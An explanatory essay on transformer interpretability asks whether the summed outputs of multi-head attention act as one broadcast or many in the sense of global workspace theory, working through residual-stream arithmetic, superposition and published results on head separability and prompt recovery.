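# Does a transformer's multi-head attention make several broadcasts at once or one summed broadcast?

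## How do attention heads communicate, and what does a global workspace broadcast?

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Most current language models are transformers that predict the next token. A transformer's characteristic component is the attention head, which copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. In multi-head attention, each layer has many heads working in parallel and adds their outputs into a single vector.

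Global workspace theory, which comes from psychology and neuroscience, holds that a mind consists of many specialised processes, most of them unconscious. In this theory, information becomes conscious when a shared "workspace" broadcasts it, meaning that the workspace makes it available to many of those processes at once.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported that a small part of a language model's internal activity has several functional properties of a global workspace. If a transformer broadcasts anything, it presumably does so through the vector that the attention heads write to. But many heads write to that vector at once, and global workspace theory includes claims about how many things a workspace can hold at a time.

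### One layer at one token position

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because it has only 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. At every token position, the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers called the residual stream. Before the first layer, this vector encodes only the token and its position in the text. Each layer then adds to the vector, and after the last layer the unembedding matrix converts it into a score for each of about 50,000 possible next tokens.

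Let x be the stream at the current position and xⱼ the stream at position j, where j runs over all positions up to and including the current one. A head h has three learned matrices, Qₕ, Kₕ and Vₕ, each of which turns 768 numbers into 64. From these the head computes three kinds of vector:

- a query at the current position, qₕ = Qₕx
- a key at every available position, kₕⱼ = Kₕxⱼ
- a value at every available position, vₕⱼ = Vₕxⱼ

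The query and the keys settle where the head draws its information from. The head takes the dot product of its query with each key and divides by 8 (the square root of 64), which gives one score per position. A function called the softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. With three positions and scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, the weights come out at about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Finally the head averages the values using these weights:

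rₕ = Σⱼ aₕⱼvₕⱼ

where aₕⱼ is the weight on position j. The result, rₕ, is a vector of 64 numbers. It mostly reflects the first position in the example, with some admixture of the other two.

Each of the 12 heads has its own softmax. Positions compete for weight within a head, because more weight on one leaves less for the rest, but heads do not compete with each other. If one head puts nearly all its weight on a name at the start of the sentence, the other 11 can still put theirs on the same name or on anything else. A head also cannot use another head's output from the same layer, because all 12 compute from the same x.

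Next comes the output projection. The usual description of a transformer stacks the 12 results end to end, which gives 12 × 64 = 768 numbers, and multiplies the stack by one 768 × 768 matrix. This makes it look as though the layer blends the heads' results before anything reaches the stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that an equivalent description keeps the heads apart. Cut the big matrix into 12 blocks of 64 columns, O₁ to O₁₂, and the multiplication becomes a sum:

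x′ = x + O₁r₁ + O₂r₂ + … + O₁₂r₁₂

Each head has its own output matrix and adds its own 768-number vector to the stream. The stacked version is popular because one large multiplication runs faster than 12 small ones. How much of each head's vector survives in the total x′ depends on the directions in which the heads write.

The second half of the layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. In GPT-2 small, it multiplies the stream by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers, passes each through a nonlinear function, and maps the results back to 768 numbers, which the layer adds to the stream, giving x″ = x′ + MLP(x′). The 3,072 intermediate units are called neurons. The MLP is the first component to receive the heads' combined output, and because it is nonlinear, it can respond to combinations, such as two heads' contributions occurring together.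 The next layer takes x″ as its input.

These equations leave out the matrices' constant offsets, or biases, and the step where GPT-2 rescales the stream to a standard size before each attention step and each MLP. Elhage and colleagues omit both because the neighbouring matrices can mostly absorb them. The exception is the scaling factor, which varies with the whole contents of the stream.

### What a head can read and what it can write

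A head's matrices are narrow, which limits its access to the stream. For example, Vₕ maps 768 dimensions to 64, so it responds to at most 64 independent directions of its input and sends the remaining 704 or more to zero. If another component changes the stream only along those remaining directions, the head's value vector does not change. The directions a component is sensitive to make up its read subspace. A head has three read subspaces, one each for queries, keys and values. The first two affect which positions the head copies from, and the third affects what it copies.

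A head's output is limited in the same way as its input. The vector Oₕrₕ is always a combination of the 64 columns of Oₕ. Those columns span the head's write subspace, and the head can change the stream only within that subspace. Multiplying the two matrices gives the OV matrix, OₕVₕ, which maps what the head reads at an attended position to what it writes at the current one. The OV matrix is 768 × 768, but its rank is at most 64 because rₕ has only 64 dimensions.

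Many models' tokenizers treat " Ralph" with a leading space as a single token but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Elhage and colleagues found heads in small models that partly specialise in this problem, and these heads show how the two halves of a head work together. At "R", the query and keys put weight on an earlier " Ralph", and the OV matrix then writes a vector that raises the score of "alph" as the next token.

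The two halves are also independent of each other, which sometimes causes errors. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This is because "in" and "at" affect only how strongly the head attends to "keep", while the head's output after attending depends only on "keep". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in one-layer models.

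### The stream as a communication channel

Heads have no direct connections to one another. A head in layer 2 can affect a head in layer 9 only through the residual stream, with or without other components in between. Elhage and colleagues described the stream as a communication channel because it performs no computation of its own and is the only route between layers.

We can calculate how well two components connect from the weights alone. If head h writes through Oₕ and a later head g reads values through V_g, the product V_gOₕ is a 64 × 64 matrix that describes the direct path from h to g. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights because they act like connections that the architecture does not explicitly contain. If the product is zero, nothing that h writes at a position directly changes the values that g computes there. If it is large, the write subspace of h and the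 read subspace of g overlap substantially. The stream as a whole is a channel, and a set of stream directions that one component writes and a later one reads is a channel in a narrower sense. The stream may contain many of these narrower channels.

Contributions to the stream also persist, because layers add to the vector and never replace it. What layer 1 writes is still part of the total in layer 12 unless a later component writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this, and suggested that they may free up space for other uses. Some MLP neurons write roughly the opposite of the direction they read, and some heads attend mainly to the current token and write a negative copy of part of it.

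Because a head's output persists through later layers, outputs from early layers can reach more components. A vector that a head writes in layer 1 of GPT-2 small is present in the input of 12 MLPs and 132 later heads at the same position, as well as the unembedding. A vector from layer 12 reaches only one MLP and the unembedding. These counts are upper bounds on the number of components that respond to the vector, since a component doesn't respond if the vector is orthogonal to the subspace it reads from.

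The stream has too few dimensions for every head and neuron to write without overlap. In GPT-2 small, the 12 heads of one layer need 12 × 64 = 768 dimensions to avoid overlapping, which is all the stream has. All 144 heads would need 9,216. The MLPs contain another 36,864 neurons, each with its own output direction. Larger models have the same problem. Elhage and colleagues estimate that the layers before the midpoint of a 50-layer transformer contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

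Models can store more features than the residual stream has dimensions by giving the features nearly orthogonal directions. This is called superposition, and its drawback is that the features interfere slightly with one another. A feature is a property of the text that a model represents by a direction in the stream, for example that the passage is in French. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions that are exactly at right angles, but for far more that are nearly so. Two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction.

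The drawback is interference, because a component that reads one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature. For random directions of equal strength, these errors grow with the square root of the number of active features. With 20 others active, the typical error is about 16% of the feature's own strength, and with 200 it is about 51%. So the method works if only a small fraction of the features are active at once. Two messages can therefore overlap in the stream and still be distinguishable, which complicates counting them.

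### Global workspace theory

The idea of a workspace came from computer science. According to *The conscious access hypothesis* (Baars, 2002), researchers in the tradition of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, first showed that a shared workspace lets specialised programs solve problems that none of them could solve alone. Nobody in that tradition connected the idea with consciousness.

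An early example was Hearsay, a speech-recognition system of the 1970s. Speech is often too ambiguous to identify from its sound alone, so Hearsay had separate modules for sound, syntax and meaning, which posted their hypotheses to a common memory and used each other's hypotheses to revise their own. It could understand almost 1,000 words from any male speaker in a normally noisy room.

Baars (1988), in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, applied this design to the mind. The book starts from a list of contrasts between conscious and unconscious processing. Unconscious processors are fast and efficient, and many run in parallel, but each handles a narrow range of material. Conscious processing is slow and error-prone, but it can deal with almost any content and relate any two contents to each other. Baars explained these contrasts by comparing the mind to an auditorium of experts who share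 one large blackboard. The experts handle routine work in their own fields without using the board. When a problem is new, or too ambiguous for any one of them, somebody writes a message on the board for all the others to see.

Four parts of this picture matter for the comparison with transformers.

- Specialised processes. The experts work mostly in isolation and in their own codes, and no central executive assigns them their tasks.
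- Competition for entry. Many processors may have something to post at the same time. Some cooperate, and a coalition of several can place one joint message, while others try to displace it.
- Limited capacity. The board cannot hold all the candidate messages together. Baars traced this to a requirement of consistency: messages that cannot be unified into a single message have to appear one after the other. The Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that people can see in two ways, is the standard illustration, since viewers see one version or the other and never a mixture.
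- Broadcast. Once a message is on the board it goes to the whole system, or more exactly to "all other specialized processors that can understand the message."

Baars required a message to be potentially available to any expert, because nobody can know in advance which experts will have something to contribute, but he did not require every expert to use it. He was fairly strict about the number of messages. In a lecture at the Collège de France, the neuroscientist Dehaene (2026) summarised the model as allowing only a single coalition of processors to send its outputs to the workspace at any given moment.

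Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, proposed that a brain might implement a global workspace as a network of neurons with long-range connections. These neurons are densest in the prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex, and they link processors for perception, action, memory, evaluation and attention. Information enters the workspace when attention amplifies its representation and the workspace neurons send signals back, so that the activity sustains itself. The process is exclusive because as one subset of workspace neurons becomes active, it inhibits the rest. The long-range connections make the content available to the other processors without moving it to a special location or changing its format.

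Their evidence includes experiments in which information is processed extensively without being broadcast. Subjects judged whether a number was larger or smaller than five. Just before it appeared, the experimenters flashed another number, too briefly and too closely surrounded by other stimuli for the subjects to see it. The unseen number still affected how quickly they responded, and brain recordings showed that it had activated the motor cortex. So a stimulus can pass through visual, semantic and motor stages in sequence and remain unconscious. On this theory, information that influences several processors along a prepared route counts as broadcast only if it is also available for unprepared uses, such as a verbal report or a new combination of tasks.

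Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, described conscious processing as temporarily selecting one piece of information and broadcasting it to all receiving processors. They called the workspace a bottleneck that can attend to only one representation at a time. But one representation can have many parts. A visual scene with many objects, for example, may still count as a single coherent content.

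Global workspace theory is a theory of access, meaning which information is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. Whether it also explains experience, such as what seeing red feels like, is disputed. The philosopher Ned Block treats access and experience as different things. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the difference will turn out to be only between the large amount of information a person could access and the small amount they can report at any given time. They expect critics to object that a language model with a workspace but no experience would refute their theory. Gurnee and colleagues take no position. We don't need to settle this dispute to ask how many broadcasts a transformer makes, because that question concerns only which components have access to what.

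### The puzzle

A transformer layer partly resembles a global workspace. Its heads select information in parallel, and the residual stream carries what they write to every later component at that position. But Gurnee and colleagues note that a transformer has no obviously separable input processors, and that any broadcast in it happens within a single forward pass, without the feedback loops that sustain a content in the brain. The heads of a layer also don't compete to write to the stream. In GPT-2 small, all 12 heads of a layer add their vectors at every position in every forward pass, and the next component receives one total.

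That leaves three ways to describe what the heads are doing. On the single-broadcast view, the heads' outputs are summed into one broadcast, much as a coalition of processors puts one joint message in the global workspace. On the parallel-broadcast view, the heads write to separate subspaces of the stream, and each subspace carries its own broadcast. On the point-to-point view, most head outputs are read by too few components to count as broadcasts, and the stream mainly carries messages between specific components.

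## What is kept and what is lost when head outputs are added?

All the heads in a layer add their outputs to one vector, which is the starting point of the single-broadcast view. A later component can sometimes recover one head's output from that sum exactly, sometimes only approximately, and sometimes not at all, depending on the directions in which the heads write and on what else is in the residual stream.

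### Why concatenation is a sum

Section 1 rewrote the output projection as a sum with one term per head. To see why this works, call the projection O and the stack of head results s. In GPT-2 small, each number in the layer's output is a sum of 768 products:

yᵢ = Oᵢ,₁s₁ + Oᵢ,₂s₂ + … + Oᵢ,₇₆₈s₇₆₈

The first 64 products involve only head 1's result, the next 64 only head 2's, and so on. Since the order of addition doesn't matter, we can total each head's 64 products separately and then add the 12 subtotals. Head h's subtotals, one for each yᵢ, make up its vector Oₕrₕ. *The Additivity of the Residual Stream* (Iyer, 2026) works through the same argument with GPT-2's biases included. Each attention layer adds one bias vector that belongs to no head, but this vector is the same for every input, so anyone with the weights can subtract it.

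The identity is exact and holds for any weights, so we can't use it to determine whether the 12 terms remain separable after the addition.

### Two heads in a four-dimensional stream

Suppose a stream has four dimensions and starts at zero, and a layer has two heads, each with a result of two numbers. Head 1 writes only to the first two coordinates and head 2 only to the last two. If head 1 adds (3, 1, 0, 0) and head 2 adds (0, 0, 2, 5), the stream becomes (3, 1, 2, 5). A later component can recover head 1's contribution in full by projecting onto the first two coordinates, and head 2's by projecting onto the last two. The parallel-broadcast view describes this situation.

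The coordinate axes are only a convenience here. Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream has no privileged basis, so rotating it along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would not change the model's behaviour. In a real model, two heads may write to completely separate subspaces even if both change all 768 coordinates.

If head 2 instead writes to the second and third coordinates, the heads share a direction. Head 1 adds (3, 1, 0, 0) as before, head 2 adds (0, 4, 2, 0), and the total is (3, 5, 2, 0). The 5 could be 1 + 4, 0 + 5 or 7 − 2, and no later operation can recover the correct split from this vector alone. Information is lost only in the shared direction. A component that reads the first coordinate still gets head 1's 3, and one that reads the third still gets head 2's 2.

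Most pairs of directions in a real stream are neither identical nor perpendicular. Suppose head 2 writes its first value along (0.1, 0, 0.995, 0), which has a cosine of 0.1 with the first coordinate, and its second value along the fourth coordinate. If head 2's result is (2, 5), it adds (0.2, 0, 1.99, 5), and the total is (3.2, 1, 1.99, 5). A component that reads the first coordinate gets 3.2 instead of 3, an error of about 7% caused by the interference that comes with superposition.

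But a component that takes the first coordinate and subtracts 0.1005 times the third avoids the error. It gets 3.2 − 0.2 = 3, exactly what head 1 wrote. Exact recovery therefore requires the write subspaces only to be independent, not orthogonal. Independent means that no head can produce a nonzero vector that the other heads could also produce together.

The correction becomes more sensitive to error as the directions approach each other. With a cosine of 0.99 instead of 0.1, the reader has to subtract about 7 times the third coordinate, so an error of 0.1 in that coordinate becomes an error of 0.7. The correction also needs enough dimensions. A reader in a four-dimensional stream has four weights, so it can cancel at most three independent directions while keeping its own signal. If there are more than three to cancel, some interference generally remains.

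### How much room the stream has

The 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small need all 768 available dimensions to avoid overlapping. A thirteenth head would raise the requirement to 832, so it would have to overlap with the combined space of the other 12.

A head's output subspace can overlap with the combined span of other heads' subspaces without overlapping with any one of them. For example, if three different lines pass through the origin of a plane, no two of them share a direction, but any vector along the third is a sum of vectors along the first two. Likewise, two 64-dimensional subspaces chosen at random in 768 dimensions almost certainly have no direction in common. Elhage and colleagues note that heads can very easily write to disjoint subspaces and not interact. This is true for a pair of heads, or for a dozen, but not for all the heads in the model at once.

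If the 9,216 numbers that the heads output could take any values, the set of head outputs that produce any given final total would have at least 8,448 dimensions. Other parts of the model also add to the stream. Expanding the sum over all layers, as Iyer does, shows that the final stream in GPT-2 small is the total of 37,034 vectors: one for the token, one for its position, 144 from heads, 36,864 from MLP neurons and 24 biases.

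These counts measure capacity, not typical use. A head may add almost nothing at a given position, or use only a few of its 64 dimensions there. From the counts, we know that the heads' write subspaces must overlap, but not how often two heads interfere in practice.

### Cirrincione's non-identifiability theorem

Cirrincione (2026) argues in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* that the problem already arises within a single layer. One theorem in the paper states that no linear map can recover an individual head's contribution from the layer's summed output. A second theorem quantifies the loss for BERT-base, a 2018 Google language model with the same numbers of layers, heads and dimensions as GPT-2 small. According to this theorem, recovering one head's contribution leaves 11 × 64 = 704 ambiguous dimensions per token in each layer, or 360,448 per layer for a 512-token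 sequence.

This claim conflicts with the example above, where a linear projection recovered (3, 1, 0, 0) from (3, 1, 2, 5). If the claim were true, it would strongly support the single-broadcast view.

The example is not a special case. BERT-base's output projection is a square 768 × 768 matrix, and a square matrix with randomly chosen entries is invertible with probability 1. If O is invertible, we can recover head 1's contribution from the layer's output y in three steps:

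- multiply y by O⁻¹, which gives back the whole stack s
- keep the first 64 entries, which are r₁
- multiply r₁ by O₁, which gives O₁r₁

All three steps are linear, so their combination is a linear map of the kind that the theorem rules out.

The proof of the theorem fails at its choice of a vector Z. Cirrincione supposes that some linear map Ψ turns the sum into O₁r₁. Adding any vector Z that Ψ sends to zero would then leave the output of Ψ unchanged. Cirrincione takes a different result r₁′ for head 1 that satisfies O₁r₁′ = O₁r₁, sets Z = O₁r₁′ − O₁r₁, and claims a contradiction. But this Z is the zero vector, so adding it doesn't change the sum and no contradiction follows. When O₁ has rank 64, no such r₁′ exists, because O₁ then sends different 64-number inputs to different outputs.

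The figure of 704 has a similar problem. Cirrincione defines the ambiguity by the combinations of head outputs that add up to zero and so don't change the sum. With an invertible O, the only such combination is the one in which every head outputs zero, so the ambiguity has dimension 0. Cirrincione acknowledges in the proof that exactly one set of head outputs is consistent with a given sum, which means the sum determines every head's contribution. But he then treats the other 11 heads' contributions as unknown and counts the dimensions they write to. Even in a model where the head outputs can't be recovered from the sum, the uncertainty about one head's contribution could not exceed 64 dimensions, because that contribution always lies in a 64-dimensional subspace.

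Cirrincione also makes a weaker claim, which is easier to defend. In a remark before the theorem, he accepts that the map from all the head outputs to their sum is generically invertible in this case. On this reading, we lose any canonical way to assign part of the sum to a particular head, unless we keep the heads' original coordinates or fix a convention for them. The 768 output numbers aren't labelled by head, so without the weights we couldn't tell which head contributed what.

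An experiment in the paper shows that a head's 64 internal coordinates have no fixed meaning. It multiplies each head's value matrix by a random invertible matrix and its output matrix by the inverse. With random weights of BERT-base's size, the layer's output changed by a relative error of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. The operation also leaves each head's contribution Oₕrₕ unchanged, so the experiment has no bearing on whether the contributions of different heads are separable.

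The absence of labels also matters less inside a trained model than to an outside observer, because later layers have fixed weights that were trained together with the output projection. If using head 1's output in a later component helps prediction, training can give that component a matrix that selects head 1's contribution and cancels the others. The component doesn't need a label, because its weights match the directions that head 1 uses.

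The rebuttal depends on O being square and invertible. A trained O may be invertible but close to singular, and recovery then amplifies small errors, as in the example with a cosine of 0.99. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found that attention outputs have an effective dimensionality of only about 60% of the full space, so a usable inverse is far from guaranteed.

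Some recent models don't have a square output projection. In DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, each layer has 128 heads of 128 dimensions. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists an output projection that maps these 16,384 numbers to a stream of 7,168, so the matrix has no inverse. The other 127 heads have 16,256 dimensions, more than enough to span the stream, so unless their write subspaces overlap heavily, they could have produced anything that head 1 wrote. In a model like this, Cirrincione's conclusion is generally correct for a single layer's output, though for a different reason than the proof gives.

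### Recovery from the accumulated stream

An invertible output projection does not by itself let later components recover the head outputs, because none of them receives a layer's attention output on its own. The MLP in the same layer reads x′, the old stream x plus the attention output. If x could be any vector, x′ would give no information about the heads, because every possible attention output would be compatible with some value of x.

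In practice x is not arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with wide streams, the token embeddings are concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, leaving most of the stream free for other components. Heads in early layers may therefore have unused dimensions to write to. This space fills up in later layers, and by the last layer of GPT-2 small no linear map can recover all the heads' results, assuming those results can vary independently.

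But the head outputs in a forward pass cannot vary independently, because they are all functions of the same prompt. The number of possible prompts is huge but finite, while the residual stream takes values in a continuous space. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) used this in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* to prove that two different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors at the last token.

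In outline, Nikolaou and colleagues argue that, for any fixed pair of different prompts, the squared distance between the two final vectors is a smooth (more exactly, real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero. We can always construct weights that distinguish the two prompts, so the function is not zero for all weights, and randomly initialised weights give the prompts different final vectors with probability 1. Nikolaou and colleagues then show that gradient descent does not move the weights into the set where the two vectors are equal. The result requires smooth activation functions, and one can break it deliberately, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings.

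A guarantee that two vectors differ is of little use if the difference is tiny. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore measured the distances between the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts in several models, about 5 billion pairs. They found no collisions, and the smallest distances were far above their threshold of 10⁻⁶. In Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

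Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that recovers the prompt from the stream vectors at every position in one layer. It works from left to right. Given the tokens recovered so far, it tries candidates for the next one, runs the model on each, and keeps the candidate whose vector matches the observed one. Using gradients to choose candidates makes this much faster than trying tokens at random. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each in GPT-2 small, the algorithm recovered every token, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Recovering the prompt from the last position's vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method for that to future work.

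Anyone who has the prompt and the weights can run the model again and read every head's output at every layer. Nikolaou and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows because the forward pass is deterministic. Cirrincione leaves open whether nonlinear methods could reduce the ambiguity about the heads. For models that meet the conditions of the injectivity theorem, this means they can remove it completely, at least in principle.

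The injectivity theorem is a result about information, and it doesn't guarantee that the model's own components can access that information. The parallel-broadcast view requires such access, because heads and MLPs must be able to separate the contents. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recovered 10-token prompts from GPT-2 small's last-layer vectors with a different search, which adjusts a trial embedding by gradient descent and picks an actual token only at the end. Their best setting recovered 97.5% of prompts exactly, but it allowed up to 2,000 optimisation steps and 10,000 candidate tokens for each position, and took about 27 seconds per token. A head or an MLP inside the model has only a single pass through a few fixed matrices.

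### Does a reader need to know the source?

So far we have asked whether something can reconstruct each head's output. But a component in a transformer may have no use for that reconstruction. If a later head g computes its values with the matrix V_g, then, leaving normalisation aside, it gets

V_gx′ = V_gx + V_gO₁r₁ + V_gO₂r₂ + … + V_gO₁₂r₁₂

Each head h contributes to g through its own virtual weights V_gOₕ. g receives head 1's contribution unmixed as long as the other terms, including the part of the old stream that g reads, are zero or small, even if the rest of the sum can't be separated. In the example with the shared direction, the component that reads the first coordinate receives an unmixed 3, although the total (3, 5, 2, 0) has no unique decomposition.

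The component that reads the second coordinate gets 5, and the total may be all it needs. Suppose the second coordinate raises the score of "alph" as the next token, and both heads add to it based on evidence at different places in the text. The unembedding can then use the total of 5 directly, and knowing that 1 came from one head and 4 from the other would not improve the prediction. Here the two heads deliver one joint message, much like a coalition in global workspace theory.

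Overlap causes problems when two heads use the same direction for different things. If the second coordinate stood for "alph" when head 1 wrote to it and for "the passage is in French" when head 2 did, a component that read only that coordinate would confuse the two. An MLP could still distinguish them by combining that coordinate with another. For instance, if head 1 always wrote to the first coordinate as well, a nonzero value there would indicate that head 1 was active. Otherwise, if the two uses often occurred together, training would presumably tend to separate them, because the errors would increase the training loss.

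Whether two heads share a channel therefore depends on the components that read the sum as well as on the heads that write to it. One component can read the two messages separately, while another reading the same sum gets only a mixture of them.

### Where the sum acts as a whole

Heads that write to orthogonal subspaces can still affect each other's messages, because most of a transformer's operations on the stream are not linear. One example is normalisation, the rescaling step that section 1 left out of its equations. It subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation that removes one direction out of 768. The division is not linear, because the standard deviation is proportional to the length of the whole centred vector, and every contribution affects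 that length.

To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore the mean and divide by the length alone. The vector (3, 1, 2, 5) has length √39 ≈ 6.24, so after division its first coordinate is 0.48. If head 2 had written nothing, the vector would be (3, 1, 0, 0), with length √10 ≈ 3.16, and its first coordinate would be 0.95. So head 2 has roughly halved the signal that a reader gets from head 1, without writing to any direction that head 1 uses. The ratio between head 1's two numbers is still 3 to 1, so normalisation changes the strength of head 1's signal but not its direction.

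The strength can substantially change what an attention head copies. In Section 1's example, three positions with scores of 2, 1 and 0 had attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If an unrelated write halved the query, the scores would become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the weights 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The head would still give the same position the most weight but would copy a more even mixture of all three.

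The four-dimensional example exaggerates the effect, since head 2 supplies most of the vector's length. If a stream consisted of 24 orthogonal contributions of equal size, removing one would change the length by about 2%. Normalisation couples every contribution to every other, but the coupling is weak unless one contribution is very large. Iyer notes that GPT-2 normalises the copy of the stream that a component reads, while the stream itself keeps the plain sum.

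Separate effects also do not add up after the softmax that turns the final scores into probabilities. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, both start with a probability of 50%, and two heads each raise the first token's score by 2. Either head alone would increase its probability to 88%, a gain of 38 percentage points. Together they increase it to 98%, a gain of 48 points rather than 76. To avoid this problem, *TPA* (2025), a method for tracing next-token probabilities back to a model's components, divides an attention layer's effect among the heads using the scores before the softmax, where the contributions do add up.

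MLP neurons go further, because they can produce something that depends on two heads jointly. Consider a neuron that adds the first and fourth coordinates, subtracts 6, and applies GPT-2's nonlinear function, GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero. Leaving normalisation aside again, the neuron responds to the earlier example as follows:

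| Heads that write | Stream | Input to GELU | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 only | (3, 1, 0, 0) | 3 − 6 = −3 | 0.00 |
| Head 2 only | (0, 0, 2, 5) | 5 − 6 = −1 | −0.16 |
| Both | (3, 1, 2, 5) | 3 + 5 − 6 = 2 | 1.95 |

The neuron is active only when both heads have written. Cirrincione observes that the MLP receives only the mixture of the heads' outputs, and treats this as a loss that a gated output projection might partly repair. But the mixture also lets a neuron detect a combination. If each MLP neuron received only one head's output, none could respond to this pair.

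When the neuron fires, it adds its own vector to the stream, possibly in a direction that neither head used. That vector can't be divided uniquely between the heads, because removing either head would remove nearly all of it. The stream still contains the heads' original contributions, (3, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 5), so later components can read either head's output separately or the neuron's response to both.

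## What would make this one broadcast rather than many?

How many broadcasts a transformer makes depends on the rule for counting them, and several plausible rules give different answers. Adding the heads' outputs together doesn't settle the count, because later components can often separate them again. Where they can't, the heads may have delivered one joint message anyway.

### Five ways to count

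In an invented example from layer 5 of GPT-2 small, two heads at one token position find evidence in different parts of the text that the passage is in French, and both write along the same direction. A third head copies the name "Marie" into a separate subspace, and the other nine write almost nothing. At this position, 93 components can still receive the result: 8 MLPs, 84 later heads and the unembedding. In this example, 60 of them respond to the French direction and only one responds to the name.

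| What we count | Number of broadcasts | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 1 | All the heads add to the same vector |
| Contents | 2 | The heads have written a language and a name |
| Acts of selection | 3 | Three heads each picked out something to write |
| Wide audiences | 1 | Only the language reaches many components |
| Moments | 1 | All the heads write in the same step |

We get one broadcast whether we count carriers or audiences, but the name is part of that broadcast only if we count carriers. If we count audiences, it is a private message to a single component. The count of contents is also less certain than it seems, since we could treat "a French passage about Marie" as one content.

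### What the theory's authors count

In Baars's auditorium, these rules usually give the same answer. One competition puts one message on one board, where all the experts can see it until another replaces it. In the Conscious Turing Machine, a formal model of global workspace theory by the computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum, processors enter chunks of information in a tournament. The winner goes into a short-term memory that holds only one chunk, and the machine sends it to every processor. Each round has one carrier, one content, one selection, one audience and one moment, so it counts as one broadcast under every rule.

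The rules for counting broadcasts give different answers for a transformer, so we have to ask which rule matters most to the theory. Counting by contents has the best support. Baars requires inconsistent messages to take turns, and Dehaene and Naccache claim that the workspace handles one representation at a time, and both of these limits apply to contents.

Gurnee and colleagues estimated that a model's J-space can hold about 25 active concepts. The J-space is the part of the model's activations that can be expressed using a few directions, each of which disposes the model to say a particular word. Dehaene and Naccache reply that some of these concepts are redundant and that others may be facets of one object or scene. They suggest that the whole may be best understood as a single "state of mind". On this reading, 25 concepts can make up one broadcast if they cohere.

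Counting broadcasts by their carriers has the least support. Hearsay's common memory held rival hypotheses at the same time, and *Why Uncertainty Is Essential for Consciousness* similarly describes the workspace as a board where modules post provisional conclusions for other modules to develop. One board can therefore hold many posts. In the brain, the proposed workspace is a network spread over many cortical areas, so it is hard to say what the single carrier would be.

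To count as broadcast, a content has to be selected and has to reach an audience. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) defines broadcast as sending the information in the workspace to a wide range of modules for further parallel processing. It adds that selective attention is needed to control what enters the workspace, because the workspace has limited capacity. According to the same paper, Baars suggested in 1988 that a representation may also have to stay in the workspace for some minimum time before a person consciously experiences it. The only measure of time within a single forward pass is the order of the layers, so the nearest equivalent would be persistence through several layers. Nearly everything in the residual stream persists in that sense, so this condition would exclude little.

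Together, these points define one broadcast as one coherent content that is selected over others and made available to the whole set of processors during the same period. This definition is a reconstruction, but each part comes from the theory's own texts.

### The workspace indicators

Butlin, Shiller and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, break the theory into four conditions, which they adapted from a 2023 survey of AI consciousness that Butlin and Long had led:

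- Modules: the system has specialised subsystems that work in parallel.
- Bottleneck: the modules connect to a workspace of limited capacity, so something has to select what enters.
- Global broadcast: information in the workspace goes to all the modules.
- State-dependent selection: what enters next depends on what the workspace already contains, which lets the workspace coordinate the modules over several steps.

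*Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) recommends using such indicators to adjust one's confidence that a system is conscious, rather than as a pass-or-fail test.

The 2023 survey considered whether the residual stream could be the workspace of a transformer. In the argument that it could, the attention heads and MLPs are the modules. The stream seems to have a bottleneck, because it has fewer dimensions than the layers that write to it; a broadcast, because later heads can use its contents at any position; and state-dependent selection, because what a layer adds depends on what the stream already holds.

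The survey found this case relatively weak. One reason was doubt that the stream is a bottleneck, since it is as wide as the model's input. The main objection was that information in a transformer never returns to the components that wrote it. If we define a module as part of a single layer, no content reaches all the modules. In GPT-2 small, for instance, nothing that layer 6 writes can reach the 72 heads of layers 1 to 6 in the same forward pass, at this position or any later one. If we instead define a module as spanning many layers, we can't distinguish the modules from the stream that supposedly connects them.

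This objection is strong against the claim that transformers have a full global workspace. It matters less for the number of broadcasts, because we can restrict the audience to the components downstream of a write and still ask how many contents reach most of them. We can't answer that question from the indicators. The 2023 survey explicitly left open how to treat a system with several workspaces that serve overlapping sets of modules, which is roughly what the parallel-broadcast view describes.

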